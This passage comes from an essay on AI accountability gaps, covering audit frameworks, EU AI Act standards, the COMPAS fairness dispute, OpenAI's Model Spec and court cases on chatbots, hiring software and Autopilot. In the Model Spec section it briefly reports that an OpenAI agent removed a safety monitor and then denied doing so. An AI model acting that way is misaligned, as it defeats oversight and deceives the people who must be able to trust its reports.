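Aviation has even stricter tests. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) report in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that a critical aircraft system may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour of use. They put the accident rate at about one per two million commercial flights and attribute this low rate to many years of joint work by manufacturers, airlines and governments. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a reminder that a mature field can still fail, particularly if business interests override its standards.

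A test for AI is harder to write because one model can do many jobs. Medical regulators handle a similar problem by basing the strictness of their controls on a device's intended use, so a tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant is in the highest. Raji and colleagues point out that the same algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with very different risks. A single settled test for all AI is therefore unlikely, just as no single test covers all machines.

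### Raji and colleagues' internal audit

Raji and colleagues wanted to close a practical gap. Companies found it hard to spot the harm their systems might do before release, and hard to trace its source afterwards. The paper proposed that a dedicated team of the company's own employees audit a product during development, with the option of advising the company to abandon it. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. Most of the audit's tools came from aerospace, medicine and finance.

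The audit has five stages, each of which leaves documents behind.

| Stage | What the auditors do | What the stage produces |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for, whom it might affect and which principles apply | An ethical review of the planned use and an assessment of its social impact |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and start listing ways the system could fail | Maps of the people involved and of the development process, and a report on the interviews |
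| Artifact collection | Gather the documents the product team should have written | A checklist, "datasheets" on the training data and "model cards" on each model's intended uses and performance |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results and a chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and plan repairs with the engineers | A final risk analysis, a repair plan, a file of the design history and a summary report |

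Raji and colleagues audit two imaginary products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The list of possible failures shows that it may not work for people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people, and the datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training images were 45 or younger. The company can train the model on more varied images and then go ahead. The other product screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could end in a child's death, so the audit might lead the company to stop the project.

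If the software company had audited its loan model like this, the applicant's lawyer could find out who made each choice and what they knew at the time. Such an audit helps a company account for its choices, but it doesn't supply a standard for judging that account, because the auditors measure the product against the company's own declared principles. Raji and colleagues accept these principles as a guide "in the absence of more formalized and universal standards". They expect engineers to ask how close the error rates of different groups must be, but they give no number. They suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering.

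Raji and colleagues also admit that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine. Outside auditors are more independent, but they usually see only a model's outputs, not its training data or earlier versions. Raji and colleagues therefore wanted internal audits to produce documents that outsiders could check.

### AI auditing since 2020

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) found that auditing was popular but still poorly defined. It warned that without common standards, it is difficult to verify a company's claim that its product has been audited. Facebook's civil rights audit of 2018 to 2020 illustrates the problem. Percy and colleagues call it the first of its kind, and note that it explicitly did not compare Facebook with other firms. Readers could learn what the auditors found, but not whether the results were good or bad by the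 standards of similar companies.

By late 2026, checks of this kind had become part of public policy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires participating companies to assign four responsibilities for risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Assurance is closest to the job that Raji and colleagues gave their auditors. In October 2026 the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which concentrates on the measure requiring these assignments because that part of the commitment most needs clarification. The report offers a detailed checklist, but companies had agreed to the measure before anyone had spelled out what would satisfy it.

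According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September.

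Under these deadlines, auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. Financial auditors, by contrast, start with accounting rules that neither they nor their clients wrote. The AI auditors could use the month to learn how each company works, but if the standards turn out vague, each auditor will have to decide with a paying client what counts as adequate.

### Europe's standards and its postponed duties

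The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness, but leaves most of the technical detail to standards. If the Commission recognises a standard and a company follows it, regulators presume that the company meets the matching duty. According to Longterm Wiki, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

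EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be ready. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a recognised standard on 14 October. The Act already required a documented quality management system covering matters such as risk management and validation, but BSI, the British standards body, points out that the Act did not define such a system in detail.

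EN 18286 specifies how a provider should organise its work. It can't set an acceptable error rate for credit models because, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains, it isn't specific to any sector. The software company could follow every procedure in it and still sell a model that misjudges 14% of recent arrivals. A regulator could at least ask whether the procedures had caught the problem and what the company did next.

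A company could also have followed the wrong standard. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, appeared in December 2023. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office indicated five months later that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. Following it therefore does not give a company the benefit of the presumption. A certified firm can still truthfully advertise that it meets a recognised AI standard, and few customers will know that the presumption does not apply.

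The standards came too late for the Act's original timetable. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists their delay among its reasons for amending the Act, along with the slow creation of national bodies to check compliance. High-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date covers standalone systems such as credit scoring, which were given 16 more months, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Authorities still began enforcing other parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

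Companies have also had to wait to learn which systems count as high-risk. The Commission was due to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 but missed that deadline, the second it had missed, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. The guidelines were still a draft in June, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

The process of drafting the standards has itself drawn a complaint about accountability. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, wanted the process to be more open. Who writes the standards matters because a company that helps write a test could make it easy to pass.

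### What practitioners know and use

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI in their core business. Eleven of them raised the lack of AI-specific standards for trustworthy AI, and eight raised the lack of tools for assessing systems. Five described confusion about what the AI Act would mean for them. The researchers found the participants through their own professional networks and included no machine-learning engineers, so the counts are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The interviews took place before EN 18286 existed.

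Participants knew older standards well, including how to get round them. Several talked about ISO 27001, a widely used information security standard, and said that bonuses often depended on certification, which gave people a reason to do the bare minimum or even to lie. Auditors sometimes discussed their findings with the company before officially recording them, so the company could respond first. Two participants mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve a company. Auditors mostly checked whether documents existed, and much less whether they were any good.

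A settled standard can therefore be easy to satisfy on paper, which weakens the idea that finishing the standards will bring accountability. Pollution limits work partly because an inspector can measure the water without relying on the factory's paperwork. Two participants similarly asked for certificates that someone could validate with numbers.

Most testing for bias was informal and depended on whether an individual took an interest. One senior data analyst described showing company leaders several versions of a model with different balances between bias and profit. The leaders chose mainly based on their financial targets. They had no common test for how much bias was too much, so their choice became the company's standard.

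### Reasonable care without a code

Courts can decide negligence cases about a technology that has no settled standard. They ask whether someone took reasonable care, and they have long applied that question to new technology. In 1928 a storm off New Jersey sank two coal barges under tow. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather warnings. No law required radios, and most tug companies did not supply them. In 1932 a US appeals court still held the tug company liable, in *The T.J. Hooper*. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

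In a later case, Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A person is careless if she skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose it costs the bank €20 to have someone read an application near the cut-off, and one reading in 100 would correct a wrong refusal that costs the applicant €5,000. The expected loss is €50, so skipping the reading is careless. The bank may reply that it doesn't know how many refusals are wrong, but a court can then ask why it never tried to find out.

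The applicant might still lose, because many legal systems restrict claims for carelessness that causes only financial loss. Someone injured by a diagnostic system would have a better chance. Negligence law also works slowly, one case at a time, and the parties' experts may disagree about what a careful firm would have done. A firm can fairly complain that it learned the standard only when a court found that it had fallen short. But the firm still has to explain its conduct, and a court can judge the explanation. Under the test for a structural gap, immature standards are a shortfall, because an ordinary court can settle the standard for the case before it.

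The EU's 2026 amendments show that it doesn't have to wait for technical standards before regulating. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were late. But in the same regulation they banned certain AI systems that can produce sexual images of people without their consent, even though there was no technical standard to apply. If a system isn't intended to produce such images but will foreseeably and repeatedly do so, the provider must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Parliament and Council explain that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Regulators will have to work out what "sufficiently"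 means, but the lack of a published standard doesn't excuse a provider.

Lechterman adds that a forum can condemn obvious wrongs before people agree about difficult cases, and that the accounts it collects help people write better standards. Percy and colleagues give an example from online gambling, where a company's model for identifying customers at risk of harm worked better for one sex than the other. Changing the model cut the difference by 44% but lost some overall accuracy. Three of the four researchers worked for the gambling software company Playtech, so this is a firm's account of its own work, but it gives a regulator a figure to demand from competitors. Better measurement won't settle how much accuracy a company should give up for equal treatment, because that is a question about values.

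### Whether tests can keep up

Experience in other industries suggests that standards mature, though slowly. Companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, and for years auditors checked them by hand, working "around the computer". Raji and colleagues recount that a fraud scandal and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s finally made companies build better controls into the systems, and that a further US law brought sweeping changes in 2002. The later standards did little to help people who had already lost money.

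AI may be different because the technology keeps changing while people write the tests. The AI Act has already had this problem. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that lawmakers then added a chapter on general-purpose models, the category that includes large language models. Lawmakers added the ban on sexual images two years after the Act became law, citing technological developments since then. The last of the Act's original duties will apply in 2028, seven years after the proposal. By then, a standard written for this year's AI agents may no longer be useful, though one for testing a credit model may be.

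Procedures go out of date more slowly than numerical limits. A rule that a company must list the ways its system could fail, test for the worst of them and record the results would apply equally to a points formula and to an agent with internet access. But a company can follow such a rule badly, and only people who understand the new system will notice. Regulators might sensibly combine lasting procedures with limits they revise often, though frequent revision makes it harder for companies to know the current rules.

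The standard of reasonable care adjusts to new technology because it depends on what a careful firm would know at the time. It is hardest to apply when nobody yet knows how to test for a danger, because an expert witness can't say which test the developer should have run. A court can still ask why the developer released the system anyway, what it expected to happen, and whether it could have started with fewer users or given the system less access.

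## Ethical disagreement about what AI should be held to

To decide whether a developer was careful enough, a court must know what the developer was supposed to be careful about, and people may disagree about that. Unlike the problem of competing technical standards, this disagreement can persist even when every test is clear. Two parties can each write a test as exact as a pollution limit, run both tests on the same records and accept both results, but they may still disagree about whether the system is acceptable because each thinks the other tested for the wrong thing.

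One of Lechterman's examples is whether an AI system may reproduce the inequalities it finds, so long as it doesn't make them worse, or must counteract them. Another is whether it should nudge its users towards some ideal of wellbeing or leave them to their own choices. In each case, engineers could build a system to either specification and measure how well it complies.

### The same defendants, counted two ways

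The best-known case concerns COMPAS, the tool that produced the risk scores in Eric Loomis's sentencing report. In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica tested it for racial bias in Broward County, Florida, which uses the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted people as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, and treated any score above 4 out of 10 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

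| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share of those not rearrested who had a higher score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those rearrested who had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a higher score who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

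ProPublica compared defendants with the same outcome. Among those who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have received a low score. The reporters concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It compared people who had received the same kind of score. Among those with a higher score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a judge could read the score in much the same way whatever the defendant's race. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Chouldechova (2017) calls this property predictive parity. She analysed the same Florida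 data and confirmed both sides' findings. At every reasonable cut-off, COMPAS had predictive parity but its error rates differed by race.

People have good reason to care about each comparison. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to mark him as dangerous anyway. A judge, who doesn't yet know who will reoffend, wants to know how far to trust a high score. All the percentages come from the same eight counts, so recounting could not show that either side had made a mistake.

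Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing error had inflated the overall reoffending rate in ProPublica's data to 45.1%, when the corrected rate was 36.2%. The error affects the figures of 63% and 59% but hardly changes the error rates that ProPublica complained about. Better data could settle a dispute about the counts, but not the disagreement over which comparison matters.

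### Why no tool could pass both tests

Northpointe could not have fixed the problem by making the error rates equal as well. Chouldechova showed this with an equation that holds for any group and any tool that sorts people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people marked high-risk who do reoffend.
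- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool marks low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool marks high-risk.

The equation follows from counting. The tool catches a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders. Multiplying the number of reoffenders it catches by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of false alarms, and dividing that by the number of people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and both have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

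| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders marked high-risk (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone marked high-risk (60% of them reoffend) | 500 | 300 |
| People marked high-risk who don't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

The tool identifies reoffenders equally well in both groups, and its warnings are equally reliable. Yet a person who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be marked high-risk if he belongs to the group with the higher base rate. This can happen even if the designer didn't use group membership.

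In the Florida data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with predictive parity could not avoid some difference in error rates between the two groups. Avoiding it would require equal base rates or a tool that raises no false alarms, and no tool that predicts crime comes close to raising none.

A designer can choose which kind of equality to give up, but every option leaves someone with a reasonable complaint. Chouldechova worked out what would happen if COMPAS kept its warnings equally reliable for both groups and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants. The tool would have had to give low scores to about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend, instead of 28%. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the reliability of the warnings differ, for example by using a different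 cut-off for each group. But then two defendants with the same score could get different labels because of their race, which many people would call discrimination.

### What the equation proves

The equation proves that when base rates differ between groups and a tool raises false alarms, the tool's positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate can't all be equal across those groups. It doesn't show which of them to give up. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

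The mathematics also doesn't justify a gap of any particular size. If the PPV in the example rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the false positive rates would fall to about 7% and 3%. The ratio would be the same, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged. A company that blames a large gap on mathematics should therefore have to explain why its tool raises so many false alarms, and why any gap remains after adjusting for defendants' records. Chouldechova found that, among people who were not rearrested, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as great for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.72 times. It is fair to ask about the remaining difference, though it isn't proof of bias, because rearrest rates may differ between otherwise similar people.

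Most importantly, the equation leaves it possible to hold someone to a chosen criterion. If a law required false positive rates within five percentage points of each other, COMPAS would fail by a wide margin in Broward County. If the law instead required PPVs within five points, COMPAS would pass. A court could easily apply either law.

COMPAS can also fail the kind of fairness test that Northpointe prefers. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women rated high-risk. By the same reasoning that clears COMPAS of racial bias, the rating overstated women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate assessment for women, but Broward County didn't use it. Officials there could be asked why, and they could not answer by citing experts' disagreement about fairness.

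How a score is used may also help decide which criterion fits. Chouldechova imagines a rule under which everyone marked high-risk gets the maximum sentence and everyone else gets the minimum. If the two sentences were a year apart, Black defendants who would not have been rearrested would serve, on average, about two and a half months longer than white defendants who would not have been. When a high score leads to punishment, false positives are a serious wrong. But some agencies use such scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble. A person wrongly marked high-risk then gets help he didn't need, and the people the tool missed have the stronger complaint.

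Even an agreed criterion may be hard to apply, because the data record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, every percentage in the dispute could be misleading.

### Checking compliance and choosing the norm

An auditor can report both sides' figures accurately and still be unable to tell the county whether to keep using COMPAS. Lechterman concludes from cases like this that accountability mainly serves to verify that people comply with settled norms, and that no theory of accountability can supply those norms. Officials who faithfully carry out a genocidal regime's orders are in many respects highly accountable, as are software engineers who report every detail to superiors bent on profit at any social cost.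 On this view, when people demand accountability from AI without agreeing on what AI should do, the demand is best understood as a prompt to work out the standard.

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, is more hopeful about finding one. His example is a bank that must justify an automated refusal to a customer. The bank might cite the past success of its machine-learning methods or the scientific rigour of its psychometric test, and the customer might be sceptical of both. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the customer's always do, she can veto even the most accurate and responsible system.

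Binns's solution is public reason, an idea from political philosophy. It holds that because people who disagree deeply about religion or morality still have to live under common rules, those rules must rest on grounds that all reasonable people could accept. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund: even if the Pope is in direct contact with God, nobody may use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. Binns would likewise require the bank to defend its system with moral principles and claims about evidence that all reasonable people could accept.

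This limit means that a rental agency can't defend a model that learned from landlords' past decisions to turn tenants away because of their religion. It also means that a tenant who once benefited from that prejudice has no valid complaint when the agency removes it from the data and his score falls. On evidence, Binns mentions online lenders that track how fast applicants scroll through the website and whether they use capital letters correctly. Such a lender would have to explain why a mere correlation is good enough grounds for refusing someone.

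One might object that democratic laws already impose such limits. Binns replies that legislators can't foresee everything an automated system might do, and that having to give an account makes a firm spell out its aims and the constraints on them. He doesn't say exactly which principles everyone shares, and he calls public reason a partial answer.

Lechterman objects that much, if not most, of the disagreement in AI ethics is already between reasons that everyone could accept. The COMPAS dispute supports his objection. ProPublica's test reflects the idea that people who stay out of trouble should run the same risk of a false label, and Northpointe's reflects the idea that a score should mean the same thing for everybody. Both appeal to equality, and neither depends on a religion or an eccentric theory of the good life. Public reason usefully excludes the worst justifications, but it would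 allow both of these.

### Plain wrongs and open choices

Lechterman's point that a forum can condemn obvious wrongs before people agree about difficult cases applies here too. He mentions photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, which people could condemn without first settling what fairness means. But this reply works best where the standard was least in doubt, and it does not resolve the COMPAS dispute.

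For harder cases, the better reply is that whoever deploys the system must choose a standard openly and defend it. The choice can't be avoided, because any cut-off favours some criteria over others, even if the person who set it never thought about them. If a bank's approved borrowers default at the same rate in two groups, the bank may still be refusing more creditworthy applicants from one of them. A rejected applicant's lawyer can ask which kind of equality the bank chose, why it suits lending, what the people who did worse under it lost, and whom the bank consulted. These questions have answers, and a regulator can find some answers poor without a complete theory of fairness.

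The applicant may accept that the bank followed its standard but insist that the standard is wrong. Her complaint is then against whoever chose it. If the bank chose it alone, the bank is judging itself by its own rule. If a legislature chose it, she can challenge the law in court or campaign to change it, and the bank only has to show that it complied. Lechterman doubts that technology professionals have the authority to settle many of these questions. He would train them to notice ethical problems and leave the decision to a fair public process that includes the people affected.

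That process doesn't have to end the disagreement. People disagree about how much tax is fair, but tax offices still hold them to the current rate. By the test for a structural gap, ethical disagreement therefore leaves a shortfall wherever some body has the authority to choose a standard but hasn't done so. The gap would be structural only if nobody could legitimately choose a standard for people who disagree, and most law would then have the same problem.

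### OpenAI's published standard

Until public bodies choose standards, developers set their own. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024 and reorganised it around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists these as faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers who build on the models, and then users, can give instructions within those limits.

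OpenAI accepts that it is taking sides on ethical questions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) acknowledged that models often work where no single answer is morally correct, and that greater intelligence won't determine which trade-offs a model should make. In its example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and a reply that first asks the user to justify the business ethically counts as a violation. Many people would prefer that the model ask, but they can see what OpenAI decided and argue with it, which they couldn't do if the preference existed only in the model's training.

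The October version also includes an answer to Lechterman's question about nudging. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who may later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user reflect, but must not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made.

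OpenAI calls the document a "transparency and accountability tool" that helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. It does help in clear cases. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Anyone who reads the section on honesty can call that a failure. The document is less useful in hard cases. Mowshowitz points out that the five values frequently conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so readers don't learn what OpenAI wants when the answer is difficult. If a model put one value ahead of another in such a case, readers would find it hard to fault the model by the text.

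Anyone can read OpenAI's Model Spec and test the company's models against it, and OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios to help. A failed test doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI has broken a promise, because the company presents the document as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of current behaviour, and admits that its models don't yet fully meet it.

Some passages of the Model Spec do commit OpenAI itself. The company promises never to use its own background instructions in products such as ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity, and says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue. An outsider would need to see those instructions and the training records to know whether OpenAI keeps its word, and the Model Spec gives nobody a right to see them.

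OpenAI also controls the standard. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. When a model's behaviour differs from the document, the company may correct either one. Because the document is published, outsiders can at least see how it changes. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found that the rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions had moved from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. He could object in public, and OpenAI has invited people to say where they disagree with the balance it struck, but the company decides what to do with their objections.

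A court or regulator could make more use of OpenAI's Model Spec than a blogger can, because it could demand the training records and treat the Model Spec as evidence of what OpenAI thought its models should do. It would also have to be free to reject the Model Spec as a standard. Someone harmed by a reply that fully complied with the Model Spec never agreed to be governed by it, and OpenAI could not answer a complaint that its rules were wrong by showing that it had followed them.

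## Whether courts and statutes already name someone who must answer

A court that rejects a company's own rules as the standard has to apply some other rule, and legal systems had many rules about harm from machines long before language models existed. Whether those rules leave an accountability gap depends on whether the injured person wants money, an explanation or someone's punishment, because different rules govern each.

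A legal system can have no gap in compensation but a wide gap in punishment. In many countries, a fund financed by motor insurers compensates the victims of hit-and-run drivers who are never traced, even though nobody has explained the crash or gone to prison for it. A public inquiry can also establish the full story of a disaster without ordering anyone to pay. Criminal courts demand the most, because serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, such as an intention to kill.

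### Four ways of making someone pay

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. A court can decide what care required even where no code exists, as the case of the tugs without radios showed.

The harm must also be foreseeable, but courts ask mainly whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. A claim may therefore succeed even if, as Matthias argues, nobody can predict a learning machine. In 1958 two boys in Edinburgh explored an open manhole that Post Office workmen had left unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned one of the boys. In 1963 the House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though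 nobody could have expected an explosion (*Hughes v Lord Advocate*).

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. A product can be defective because its design is unsafe, because one item left the factory different from the design, or because the maker failed to warn of a danger. Where this liability is strict, the maker can't avoid it by showing that it had lost control of the machine. Many US states apply a less strict test to designs and warnings, based on what a reasonable maker would have done.

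Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, and the claimant need not find out which manager was at fault. Joint and several liability, mentioned earlier in the example of two firms whose errors caused one loan application to fail, lets a claimant recover the full sum from any one of several wrongdoers.

| Doctrine | Who pays | Which source of the gap it gets round | What the claimant still has to show |
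|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Immature standards, because the court decides what care required | Carelessness, causation and a foreseeable kind of harm |
| Strict product liability | The manufacturer | Loss of human control, because the maker's care is irrelevant | A defect, and that it caused the harm |
| Vicarious liability | The employer | Many contributors within one firm | A wrong by some employee |
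| Joint and several liability | Any one wrongdoer, in full | Many contributors in different firms | That the defendant is liable for the same harm as the others |

None of these doctrines removes opacity, which is a matter for the rules on evidence. Legislatures, rather than these doctrines, settle ethical disagreement when they choose a standard, for example by banning discrimination in hiring.

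Vicarious liability is hard to apply to software because it requires a wrong committed by a person, and software is not a legal person. A court can avoid this difficulty by treating what the software does as the firm's own act.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

A Canadian tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, took that route in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). On the day in November 2022 when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week. The airline refused because its actual policy didn't allow applications after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

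Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website". The airline also blamed the customer, who could have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

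He found negligent misrepresentation, which in Canada requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and resulting damage. He awarded $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply, and the dispute ended.

The chatbot's opacity didn't matter, because Rivers could decide the case without knowing what kind of system it was, which Air Canada never told the tribunal. When the airline offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, he assumed that such evidence would not have helped it and accepted Moffatt's figure. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, and it disadvantages a party that holds relevant records but doesn't produce them.

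The case was easy, though, because the airline's own policy page proved the chatbot wrong and nobody had to argue about the standard. Business Law Today also points out that this was not a court decision, and judges elsewhere are free to ignore it.

### Workday and its customers

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a software company, instead of the employers that had rejected him. He is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and he says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's screening software. All of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection within the hour.

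In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, and that US discrimination laws bind employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had given it the job of rejecting applicants. By contrast, Lin reasoned, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out every applicant over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent because it takes no part in that decision.

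At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". She also refused to distinguish between handing a decision to a person and handing it to software, because that distinction would let employers avoid the law by buying a program.

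But Lin's imaginary vendor knows what its tool does, so the gap she closed is not Matthias's gap, in which nobody knows. She dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. His claims of "disparate impact", for which intent is irrelevant, survived. For those, Mobley must show that a specific practice excludes a protected group significantly more often than others and causes the difference. Lin had to assume for this ruling that his allegations were true, and he still has to prove them.

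According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin gave preliminary permission in May 2025 for other applicants to join the age claim. In July 2025 she extended the group to people whom Workday's HiredScore features had scored, ranked or screened, and required the company to identify the customers that used those features. Workday therefore had to disclose information that no rejected applicant could have found, before anyone had proved it liable.

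In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law even for people who live and applied elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its Californian headquarters. She also let Mobley's side argue that the software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday denies discriminating and says its tools don't make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", which leaves those decisions with its customers. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates. Experts told the reporter that such lawsuits may be rare because many applicants don't know that an employer used AI.

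### Tesla and its driver

On 25 April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. An order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) lists their claims as defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Tesla blamed the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. This was plausible, because McGee conceded that he had not been driving safely. But Judge Beth Bloom held that his fault did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly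 as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*. The claim about warnings survived partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen. If drivers can't easily use the manual, it is a poor basis for Matthias's line between the manufacturer's responsibility and the operator's.

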